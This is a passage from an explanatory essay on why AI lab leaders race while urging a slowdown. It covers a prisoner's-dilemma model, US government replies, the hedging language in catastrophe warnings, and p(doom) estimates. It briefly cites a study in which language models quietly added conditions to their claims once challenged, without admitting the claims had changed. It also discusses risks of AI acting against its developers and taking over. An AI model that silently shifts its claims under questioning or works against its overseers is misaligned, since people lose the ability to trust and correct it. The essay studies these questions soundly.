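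Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he adds that this doesn't mean researchers should collectively accelerate such research greatly. He hopes that labs will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce.

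Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a shorter version of this case to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and that his company wanted to say so openly and work with the government to prevent it. He suggested a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. He was building these models because he expected the benefits to be much larger than the harms, provided someone managed the risks.

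In July 2026 Altman moved from advocating licensing of models to advocating pacing them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that he told journalists on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' petition. His reason, given on a podcast, was that society may need time to "harden" against each new level of capability. Amodei's reason is slightly different, in that he wants to give the labs time to fix their models.

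### Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than the others and has helped found two companies that build it. He backed OpenAI in 2015 partly because he didn't trust Google to take the danger seriously. In July 2023, four months after signing the pause letter, he launched xAI. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build a good superintelligence. He thought a curious enough AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. That is not very reassuring, since an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with lab mice. Choe reports that when Amodei published his plan in September 2026, Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

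Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, mainly talks about science when he explains why he builds AI. His best example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change and should respond faster than it has to climate change. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists leaders at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

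The founders' distrust of one another helps explain why there are so many of these companies. According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind, and later the founders of Anthropic and xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company gave its founders more say over how AI would develop, but also added a competitor for the existing companies to worry about.

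### When does it make sense to race and ask for a speed limit?

The leaders differ in emphasis but share an argument. They say that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it. They also argue that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful one, so the careful companies should stay at the frontier and use warnings to persuade governments to restrain every company.

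A simple game with invented numbers shows when the last two steps hold. Suppose two companies each choose to race or to go slowly. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if both race, 15 per cent if only one does, and 5 per cent if neither does. Each company really fears disaster, and counts each percentage point of risk as a loss of 1. It also gains 12 by getting ahead of its rival and loses 12 by falling behind. Its results are as follows.

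| | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **The company goes slowly** | −5 | −27 |
| **The company races** | −3 | −20 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by racing. If the rival goes slowly, racing gets the company −3 instead of −5, and if the rival races, it gets −20 instead of −27. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with −20, though each would prefer the −5 it would get if both went slowly. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can reach the better result by itself, but a law that slows both of them would get them there. A company in this position can therefore race while lobbying for such a law without being hypocritical.

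The result depends on how much the company values being ahead. If being ahead is worth more than 10, the company races whatever its rival does. If it is worth between 5 and 10, the company will go slowly as long as its rival does, so a promise that each can check may be enough, even without a law. Amodei's evaluators would help most in this case, because they would let each company see whether the other was cheating. If being ahead is worth less than 5, a company that fears disaster should slow down alone, since the risk it removes outweighs the lead it gives up. A leader who says "We can't slow down alone" is therefore partly saying how much they value the lead.

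A commercial company makes money from being ahead, but leaders say their lead also makes the world safer, because a careless rival in front would be dangerous. Both companies in the game may believe this about each other, though they can't both be right. Their mutual suspicion can keep the race going even if their leaders would give up the profits.

The game also gives a rough test of sincerity. A company with no fear of disaster would gain nothing from a rule that slowed everyone equally, since it would end up level with its rival either way. It would ask for a rule only if the rule hurt its rivals more or if asking brought some other benefit, such as attention, and critics accuse the labs of wanting that. A sincere company that already leads would also like a rule that froze everyone in place, because it would lower the danger and keep the lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would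 not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which makes his proposal easier for other companies to accept but weaker evidence of his motives.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei's claim that AI was coming anyway is plausible over a long period. In January, he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. But following it takes computing power that hardly anyone can afford. Pachocki says that progress follows computing power, and that even new algorithms tend to come from those who have a lot of it. Axios calls the construction now under way the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The leaders of the few companies making that bet, with investors' money, could choose not to. Amodei's own plan to hold China back by denying it chips would make no sense if powerful AI emerged almost by itself.

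It also matters a lot how much later other companies would have built the technology "anyway". If they would have reached today's frontier six months later without Anthropic, then Anthropic has used up a quarter to a half of the year or two that Amodei now wants to gain. Nobody knows the real figure. But if a year matters enough for Amodei to ask for a slowdown, he can't justify his company's existence by saying that others would have moved "nearly as fast" without it.

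Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a commentary for Tech Policy Press, goes further, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it complains about. This is a fair objection, since "someone else would do it" can justify keeping up with a careless rival, but a company in first place has no one to keep up with. Amodei would reply that the leader can pull the others towards better habits. He would then have to prove that those habits spread faster than his company's lead speeds everyone up.

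There is some evidence that AI companies adopt each other's good practices. Amodei offered outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and Choe reports that Altman committed OpenAI to the same idea within hours. But this was the least demanding of the three steps. Neither man promised that day to hold back his next model regardless of what the other did.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies could "stop any time" (KTRH, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026). This is literally true, even for a company acting alone. OpenAI interrupted its own training after the Hugging Face incident, and Pachocki says that it will withhold further scaling by itself if necessary. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". When leaders say they can't stop, they mean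 that they would lose ground and that the race would go on. This may be an excellent reason to continue, but they are still responsible for choosing to do so.

### Washington's reply

Governments would have to accept the last step of the argument, and the American government mostly hasn't. On 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay and four days before Amodei's, Bessent said that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). After Amodei's essay, the administration flatly rejected the calls for a slower pace and cited the race with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026), in effect replying that China would not pause.

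China's statements gave this reply some support. According to the same report, the Chinese foreign ministry criticised the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". But the ministry was answering companies, and Washington wasn't offering a mutual slowdown that it could refuse. Häggström thinks people who make the "but China" argument overlook that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world. He is probably right about what they want, but in the game above, the two players race even though both dread disaster.

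The reply only partly answers Amodei. He agrees that the United States shouldn't stop alone. He wants the democracies to use up part of their lead, and whether they can do that without falling behind depends on how big the lead is. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms "distill" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. If Chinese companies are partly copying, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. Bessent concluded instead that America needed more open-source models of its own. Neither conclusion is safe without knowing how much of China's progress comes from copying.

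Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the assumption, shared by Amodei and Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. He accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Amodei had compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, but that comparison describes a gap of centuries and doesn't show that three years of AI would produce one.

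The plan to alarm governments could also backfire. A leader who wants a government to restrain AI has to convince it that AI is immensely powerful, and a government that believes this may decide that it has to build the most powerful AI first. Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos as a step towards AGI and, in the same testimony, urged Congress to compete harder. Axios reports that in July Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

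The alarm did have some effect. In October, Bessent said that the labs must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a warning system with China for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In November, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for such incidents, and a White House accord that recommended something like his embedded evaluators. The government had moved towards watching AI more closely, which is useful, but it hadn't agreed to slow its development.

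### Does the argument excuse too much?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the companies' conduct is morally impermissible even if their leaders have explained it truthfully. He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing the whole family in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and the possible victims included everyone alive, who, unlike the taxi passengers, had not been asked.

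He wants collective consent through elections in which voters understand the risk and candidates argue about it. He doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto, because that would end most large projects. He also thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

The obvious reply is that if Altman didn't drive the family over the bridge, someone else would. His driving would then add only the difference between his risk and the other driver's, and might even reduce the danger. Häggström lists this argument among his explanations for the companies' behaviour, along with market incentives, confidence that "we can handle it" and the belief that one's own company ought to get there first. But he insists that explaining behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. Someone who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma can also explain why, but if all the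 players act on that reasoning, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

He is right that the reply would excuse too much if nothing limited it. A company could use it to defend releasing a model it knew was dangerous, as long as a competitor was about to release a worse one. For the reply to work as an excuse, at least two things must be true: the rival would do the same thing about as soon, and the company is doing it more safely. The first is doubtful for whichever company is in the lead, and a company is a poor judge of whether it is safer than its rivals.

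Häggström wrote a year before the leaders began asking for a slowdown, and their requests answer part of his objection. A player who defects while working to change the rules behaves better than one who only defects, particularly if he pays for the effort. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposed law on testing. But the requests didn't give the public any more say in the risk, and when Washington refused to slow the race, the companies carried on without the public's consent.

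The leaders do accept some limit. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This promise separates his position from the view that anything a rival might do is permissible. But he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, and a company with a rival close behind it will always have a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping.

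## How do the warnings use words such as "could", "may" and "within a decade"?

Most warnings about AI contain what linguists call hedges, words or clauses that limit how strongly a speaker commits to a claim. Warnings that sound equally alarming can therefore commit their speakers to very different things. Christiano wrote that most people "could" die, and Amodei wrote that biological dangers "may soon" arrive. Amodei's promise to stop is also hedged, because it depends on a condition he hasn't spelled out.

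### What "could" means

Linguists have studied hedges since 1973, when George Lakoff wrote about expressions such as "sort of", which blur the edge of a category. Ken Hyland, who studies scientific writing, later defined hedging more broadly as "the writer withholding full commitment to statements". Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, quote this definition and a famous example, "We wish to suggest", from James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 announcement of the structure of DNA. Greg Myers, another linguist, claimed that an unhedged sentence in a research article is "probably not a statement of new knowledge".

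Semantics, the study of meaning, gives a more exact account of "could" and "may". "It could happen" is true if the event happens in at least one of the futures that fit what the speaker knows, however unlikely that future is. The sentence is therefore true of a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and of a tossed coin with a one-in-two chance of landing heads. It also doesn't become false if the event fails to happen. If the coin lands tails, it was still true before the toss that it could land heads.

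In conversation, people usually take "could" to mean more than that something is possible. Speakers don't usually mention that a ceiling could fall in unless it has a crack, so listeners assume that a danger someone mentions is serious. But the speaker has only suggested that it is serious, and can later say "I only said it could" without contradiction.

"Could" can also express ability. When Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", he meant that it would be able to. Ability is easy to confuse with possibility in a sentence like Hubinger's "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The sentence can mean that AI will be powerful enough to kill everyone, or that it may actually do so. LeCun, who doubts that machines would wish to dominate, can accept the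 first claim and reject the second. Hubinger evidently meant the second, because he went on to give odds.

### Kinds of hedge

"Could", "may" and "probably" are modal hedges. A temporal hedge places a claim in a time span, either exact ("within the next decade") or open ("soon"). A conditional hedge makes a claim depend on something else. A personal hedge, such as "I think", presents a claim as one person's opinion.

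A scope hedge instead widens the range of outcomes that a claim covers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent who thinks that AI will rule over us but keep us alive can therefore give the same answer as one who thinks it will kill us. Because more outcomes would make the claim true, a speaker can be more confident of it.

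| Hedge | Example | What the speaker commits to | What would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | "could spell the end" (Hawking) | Nothing the speaker knows rules the disaster out | Something already known that ruled it out |
| Temporal, exact | "within the next decade" (Hubinger) | The event happens by a certain date | The date passes without the event |
| Temporal, open | "soon" (Amodei) | The event happens before long | No particular date; only a long wait counts against it |
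| Conditional | "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" (Christiano) | The outcome follows if the condition holds | The condition holds and the outcome doesn't follow |
| Personal | "I expect" (Christiano) | The speaker holds the belief | Evidence that the speaker doesn't hold it |
| Scope | "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (survey) | At least one of the outcomes happens | None of them happens |

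The table treats each hedge separately, but speakers usually combine them. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10 per cent with his timeframe of a decade, so if everyone is still alive in 2036, that alone won't refute him. Personal hedges such as "I think" also protect a speaker less in practice than in logic. If someone says "I think it will rain" and it stays dry, people still say he was wrong, even though he did think so.

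Using "once" instead of "if" can remove a condition from a forecast almost unnoticed. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) quotes Bill Gates as writing that we will have an incredibly powerful AGI "once developers can generalize a learning algorithm". With "once", Gates assumes that developers will succeed and leaves only the date open.

### The warnings word by word

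Good put his warning in a proviso to his claim about the last invention people need ever make, which holds only "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The sentence promises a benefit and only implies the danger. Good didn't say in it what would happen if the machine weren't docile, so strictly speaking nothing an unruly machine did could prove him wrong. The word "enough" also covers a large assumption, that the machine itself would supply the method for controlling it.

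In 2014 Hawking said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He described about the worst outcome imaginable, but said only that it "could" happen. "Full" limits the claim to AI far beyond anything that existed in 2014, and "the development of" makes it conditional on someone building such AI. He gave no date. Even if people build full artificial intelligence and live safely alongside it for centuries, his statement will still have been true when he made it. Critics who thought him wrong had to dispute the implication that the danger was serious, because his literal claim was almost impossible to deny.

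*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "Probably" is stronger than "could", but here it applies to the ranking, so someone who thought every threat to humanity's existence was tiny could agree with him. Musk's "our biggest existential threat" is also a ranking and doesn't indicate how large the threat is.

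In June 2026 Amodei wrote, without a hedge, that cyber risks "will not be the last that we must face". He added that he believed biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy, meaning AI acting against its developers' wishes, "may not be far behind". "I believe" makes the forecast personal, "may" makes it a possibility, and "soon" leaves the date open. He dated the autonomy risks only in relation to the biological ones. He was also forecasting risks rather than disasters, so he was saying that a possibility of harm might arise. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "the risks are clearly here". Given his earlier hedges, that can safely be read as covering only the cyber risks, though a reader could easily take it to cover all of them.

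Pachocki used hardly any modal hedges in his best-known sentence. He wrote that he believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree to continue responsibly ...". "No lab" is unqualified and includes his own, but the end of the sentence is much softer. "Responsibly" makes it a judgement about conduct rather than a prediction that something will go wrong. "At maximum speed" leaves room for scaling slightly more slowly, and "for much longer" suggests that full speed was still acceptable when he wrote it on 6 September. He didn't say how long "much longer" is or what would end it, so three months later nobody can say whether the time is up.

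Christiano (2026) expressed more confidence that people would lose control of superintelligence than that most people would die as a result. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that if superintelligence arrives before "more robust alignment" does, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and "If that happens then most people could die." "I expect" ordinarily means that he thinks the loss of control is more likely than not, while "could" leaves the likelihood of the deaths open. Reporting that Christiano expects most people to die would therefore overstate his claim. In Toronto two months later, he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, which is stronger wording than "could", but "many" can be far fewer than "most".

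Christiano's condition is weak because "more robust" means better than today's alignment, but he didn't say how much better. If somebody builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, his defenders can say that alignment must have improved enough. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, left himself even more room when he wrote that a loss of control "is entirely possible if we do not act". He can explain a loss of control by saying that we didn't act, and he can explain its absence by saying that somebody did or that the possibility didn't come about.

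### Stacked hedges

Hedges weaken a claim most when each one applies to a separate step. Looking back on 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote that AI "might in the future be capable of" misbehaviour that "in extreme cases could even threaten humanity itself". For disaster to follow, AI has to become capable of the misbehaviour, the misbehaviour has to be extreme, it has to threaten humanity, and the threat has to come true. A reader could fairly give each step a chance of one half once the earlier ones have happened, which makes the chance of disaster one in sixteen, or a chance of one tenth, which makes it one in ten thousand.

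Counting the hedges in a claim isn't enough to show how weak it is. In "it may possibly happen", "may" and "possibly" apply to the same step in the argument, and most people hear one doubt expressed twice.

Amodei began that sentence with "It was clear to Anthropic", but the claim that followed was only that something might happen. Other speakers also put a strong word in front of a weak claim. Hubinger wrote "really do earnestly believe", followed by "could". Ball wrote "entirely possible", although a thing is either possible or it isn't. The strong word expresses how sincere or sure the speaker is. The weak word still limits what he is sure of, though a hurried reader may remember only the strong one.

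Sometimes a writer is confident only that something "could" happen. Pachocki wrote in an essay that he had "a strong expectation" that progress at this speed "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". A summary on the forum LessWrong changed this to a claim that he expects recursive self-improvement in a few years, dropping "could" and adding a date he had attached to a different forecast. The change matters because Pachocki wants labs to slow down. He was confident that progress could continue at this speed but hoped that people would decide against it, so "will" would have misrepresented him.

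### Open and exact dates

A speaker who gives a date can be proved wrong. Good's forecast for the twentieth century clearly failed, but if he had written "eventually", it could still come true. Critics who mock Hinton for his forecast about radiologists can do so because he said five years.

Giving a distant date protects a speaker from being proved wrong almost as well as giving no date. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's existential risks, recounts how the inventor Ray Kurzweil confidently predicted that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far outruns our own, would arrive in 2045. That date is still nineteen years away, so nobody can yet fault him for missing it.

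Company leaders tend to be more exact about what AI will be able to do than about the harm it will cause. Amodei wrote that if the present trend in AI's abilities continues "for only a year or two longer", we are likely to get what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Readers will be able to check that by the middle of 2028, if they can agree on what counts as a genius. In the same essay, he wrote that biological risks may follow "soon". Progress in AI follows measurable trends, but there is no trend from which to predict the first large AI disaster. That is a decent reason for the difference, though it still makes the most frightening part of the warning the hardest to check.

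*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting forecasts of AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition, and that companies present AGI as imminent when they want investment and as distant when it suits them. This may be true of some companies, but the dates the paper lists don't show it. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In June 2025 his co-founder Hassabis said that it would begin to happen in 2030. These forecasts were made fourteen years apart, with several funding booms in between, but their dates differ by only two years.

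### Are the hedges accuracy or insurance?

One reason to hedge is accuracy. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so anyone who says that it will, or that it won't, claims more than he knows. Scientists routinely hedge new findings, and a warning about a technology that doesn't exist yet has weaker evidence behind it than most new findings. Christiano admits that his forecast for fully automated AI research runs from several months to several years, which sounds less authoritative than a narrower range but is more honest.

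Others see hedges as a way to get the attention an alarming claim attracts without risking being wrong. If disaster comes, the speaker can say he warned us, and if it doesn't, he can say he only said "could". Wikipedia's editors call one version of this "weasel words", phrases meant to create "an impression that something specific and meaningful has been said" when it hasn't. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe argued that a discussion becomes pointless if someone keeps evading commitment or never gives way.

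A good way to tell an accurate hedge from one used only as insurance is to ask the speaker what evidence would make him change the word. An accurate hedge reflects a particular doubt, so the speaker should be able to say what would settle it, or at least what would move him from "could" to "probably" or "probably not". Someone who hedges only as insurance needs wording that fits every outcome, so he has good reason not to answer. He could invent an answer, but if he gave it in public, critics could hold him to it and the hedge would lose most of its use as protection.

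A hedge that was there from the start also deserves more credit than one added under questioning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine AI models give verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas and then defend them against critical questions. The weakest defences contained about 13 words such as "could" and "might" per thousand, against about 9 in the better ones. Typically, the model added conditions to its claim only after it was challenged, without stating that the claim had changed. The experiment tested language models, not people, and didn't establish whether a particular retreat was justified.

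Christiano does fairly well on both counts. His hedges were in the original text and differ from claim to claim, and he supplemented the vague "very near term" with a risk of 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. He also explained that his worry rests on AI taking over AI research and on training that rewards a system for getting as much reward as it can. Evidence that either was less of a problem ought to lower his estimate. Some readers on LessWrong suspected that he had softened the statement because he was becoming a director of OpenAI, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. Both may be right, but the directorship can't have restrained him much, because his Toronto lecture was blunter.

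Amodei's warning about cyber risks can be checked, because he states it without a hedge and names his evidence, a model that can find serious flaws in real software. His warning that biological risks "may soon follow" is harder to judge, because he doesn't say what would justify dropping the "may". In the same essay he uses stronger words for good news, saying that AI "seems likely" to greatly increase the supply of new drugs. He might think the cures are more probable than the weapons, in which case the difference in wording is accurate. Pachocki's "for much longer" and Ball's "if we do not act" are too vague to check. Both men could fix that by naming a date or a test, but Hawking has died and can't clarify his warning.

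### Can anyone count the hedges?

Researchers have tried to measure hedging on a larger scale, most simply by counting words. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, uses a list of 21 hedging terms, including "could", "may" and "if", and a list of 11 certainty terms, including "clearly" and "inevitable". The score is the number of hedges minus the number of certainty terms, per thousand words:

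$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{\text{hedges} - \text{certainty terms}}{\text{words}} \times 1000$$

This measure can make a firmer claim look much less sure, as two of the warnings above show. Hawking's sentence has 14 words and one hedge, "could", so it scores 71. Christiano's two sentences about losing control have 25 words and three hedges, "if" twice and "could" once, so they score 120. Yet Christiano said he would expect a permanent loss of control under a stated condition, while Hawking committed himself to almost nothing.

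The lists are also unreliable. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of medical notes, combined two existing lists into 536 hedging terms and had three reviewers check them. The reviewers judged that more than a quarter of the terms weren't hedges, because 104 made no difference to certainty and 46 increased it.

*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) shows that such counts can be badly misleading. Chen analysed 85 interviews with four commentators, among them the investor Ray Dalio and the economist Kenneth Rogoff. Counting words month by month, he found that all four used more emphatic language when they were gloomier. For Dalio the correlation was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Two other widely used word lists gave much the same result. Chen then had a language model classify all 32,625 sentences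 by their meaning, and Dalio's correlation fell to 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance. The link between gloom and emphasis was no longer significant for any of the four, and for three of them gloomier months now went with more hedging.

Chen found the reason in Dalio's sentences, 547 of which the word list had marked as highly certain. The model rated 223 of those differently. The list counted Dalio's statement that he was "never absolutely totally confident" as emphatic because it contains "never" and "absolutely", and it counted "a certain body" as an expression of certainty. It also ignored softening words, so "almost everything" scored the same as "everything". Chen's own list of hedges would do poorly on AI warnings because it includes "risk", which usually names the subject of the warning, and leaves out "may".

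Chen's evidence that word counts give wrong results is stronger than his evidence that pessimists hedge. He had no human judgements to check the model against, only a second model. When he compared the two on samples of single sentences, both models' ratings showed almost no link between gloom and hedging, and a slightly larger one between gloom and emphasis. His correlations between gloom and hedging hold for whole months, and a speaker who hedges more in a gloomy month may be hedging about something else. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out a further weakness, that language models may judge how certain a text is partly from its topic. A model trained on many alarming articles about extinction might classify a careful sentence on the subject as alarming.

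In an earlier study of the debate over genetically modified food, Choi and colleagues planned to use hedging to measure whether supporters or opponents sounded more scientific. They trained a program on biology papers and Wikipedia articles in which people had marked the uncertain sentences. The program did well on similar texts but failed on writing about modified crops, so they never compared the two sides.

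They also labelled 200 sentences by hand. Where both annotators agreed, 20 per cent of the sentences from scientific abstracts were uncertain, compared with 28 per cent of those from newspapers. The difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample, but it ran against the common belief that journalists remove the hedges when they report science. Even people found the task hard, and the annotators disagreed about whether "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain.

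Scoring a long text also requires a way to combine the scores of its sentences. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) scores each sentence of a paper for certainty and takes the lowest score, because an average would hide a few doubtful sentences among many neutral ones. That suits a scientific paper, where one doubt may undermine the result. But in an essay like Amodei's, which also covers taxes and drug approval, the least certain sentence may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

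Nobody seems to have published a count of hedges in AI warnings. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still fairly little large-scale research on how people talk about AI, and the studies it describes deal with themes, keywords and sentiment. *From paperclips to bombs* measures how often writers on LessWrong discuss different kinds of risk. The most relevant study is a close reading by Garibay-Petersen and colleagues of 31 public texts by AI's enthusiasts, alarmists and critics. They argue that claims about an inevitable future leave less room for democratic choice. However, they chose the texts by hand, and they acknowledge that short pieces for a general audience may omit the writers' more careful views.

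It is therefore unclear whether the warnings have become more or less hedged since 2023, or whether company leaders hedge more than academics. Answering either question would require recording which outcome each hedge applies to, so that Christiano's "could" isn't counted as a hedge on his claim about losing control. Even then, the figures wouldn't show whether a speaker hedged to be accurate or to avoid being proved wrong. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), a study of overconfident language in AI models, reports that existing methods don't distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy.

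## What does an expert mean by a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe?

Some of the people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe also estimate how likely it is. Researchers call this number p(doom), with p for probability, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A p(doom) of 10 per cent is a degree of belief, meaning the speaker is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer who gives a young driver a 10 per cent chance of an accident this year has counted the accidents of thousands of young drivers, but nobody can do the same for superintelligences because there haven't been any.

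A person's degrees of belief can be tested if they state enough of them. When a good weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about one such day in ten. But AI can wipe out humanity only once, and nobody would then be alive to check the forecasts. If humanity survives, that outcome will be consistent with both Hinton's view that survival was more likely and LeCun's certainty of it.

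### What the best-known figures refer to

Hinton's figure is probably the most quoted, and he came to it reluctantly. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he put it "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". By 2024 he said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50 per cent, but that other people's were lower, and that taking account of everybody he knew brought him to 10 to 20 per cent.

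This is a sensible way to form a belief, since someone who disagrees with well-informed colleagues should suspect that he has missed something. But it makes Hinton's public figure less useful as independent evidence, because the figure presumably already reflects LeCun's optimism. Averaging Hinton's number with LeCun's would therefore count LeCun's view twice.

Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent also refers to different events in different articles. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, it is the chance "that these things will take over", and he calls the estimate a "wild guess". In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, it is the chance of human extinction within three decades. An AI that took over might keep people alive, so takeover should be more likely than extinction. Hinton doesn't claim that much precision, and he told CNN that people who give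 such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong". When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on stage two years later, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). These add up to 100 per cent and leave no room for a mixed result, so he can't have meant them exactly. "Really, really badly" could also cover a worldwide dictatorship that kills few people. Yet *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's p(doom) as 10 to 25 per cent and defines it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is narrower than anything he said in those two interviews.

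Musk's figure comes with even less detail. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) says he has put the risk of AI destroying the world as high as 20 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists him at 10 to 30 per cent, and neither source gives a date.

Hubinger was more exact when he backed Coxon in September 2026. Axios reports that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), combines the number with his ambiguous "could", so it is less clear what has a 10 per cent chance.

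| Speaker | Date | Chance | Event | Time span | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2024 | over 50% | "Existential threat" | None given | None given | His own filmed remarks |
| Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None given | The Conversation |
| Hinton | 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given | None given | Fortune |
| Musk | By 2025 | up to 20% | AI destroys the world | None given | None given | Axios |
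| Amodei | 2023 | 10–20% | "This will go wrong" | None given | None given | Fortune |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | Axios |
| Hubinger | 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years | None given | Axios |
| Christiano | September 2026 | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None given | His statement on joining OpenAI's board |
| Christiano | November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | 3 years | Development at full speed | Wells |

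In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano showed how much an estimate depends on the event chosen. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 per cent, in a column that runs from 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01 per cent for LeCun. It warns that people define doom differently and make different assumptions. But a reader who takes the column as a ranking of pessimists will place Christiano far above Hinton, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts both men at about 50 per cent.

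### Converting the figures

Two people who both say "10 per cent" can disagree considerably if they have different time spans in mind. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *h*. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h* and through ten years with that number multiplied by itself ten times. A 10 per cent risk over a decade therefore means

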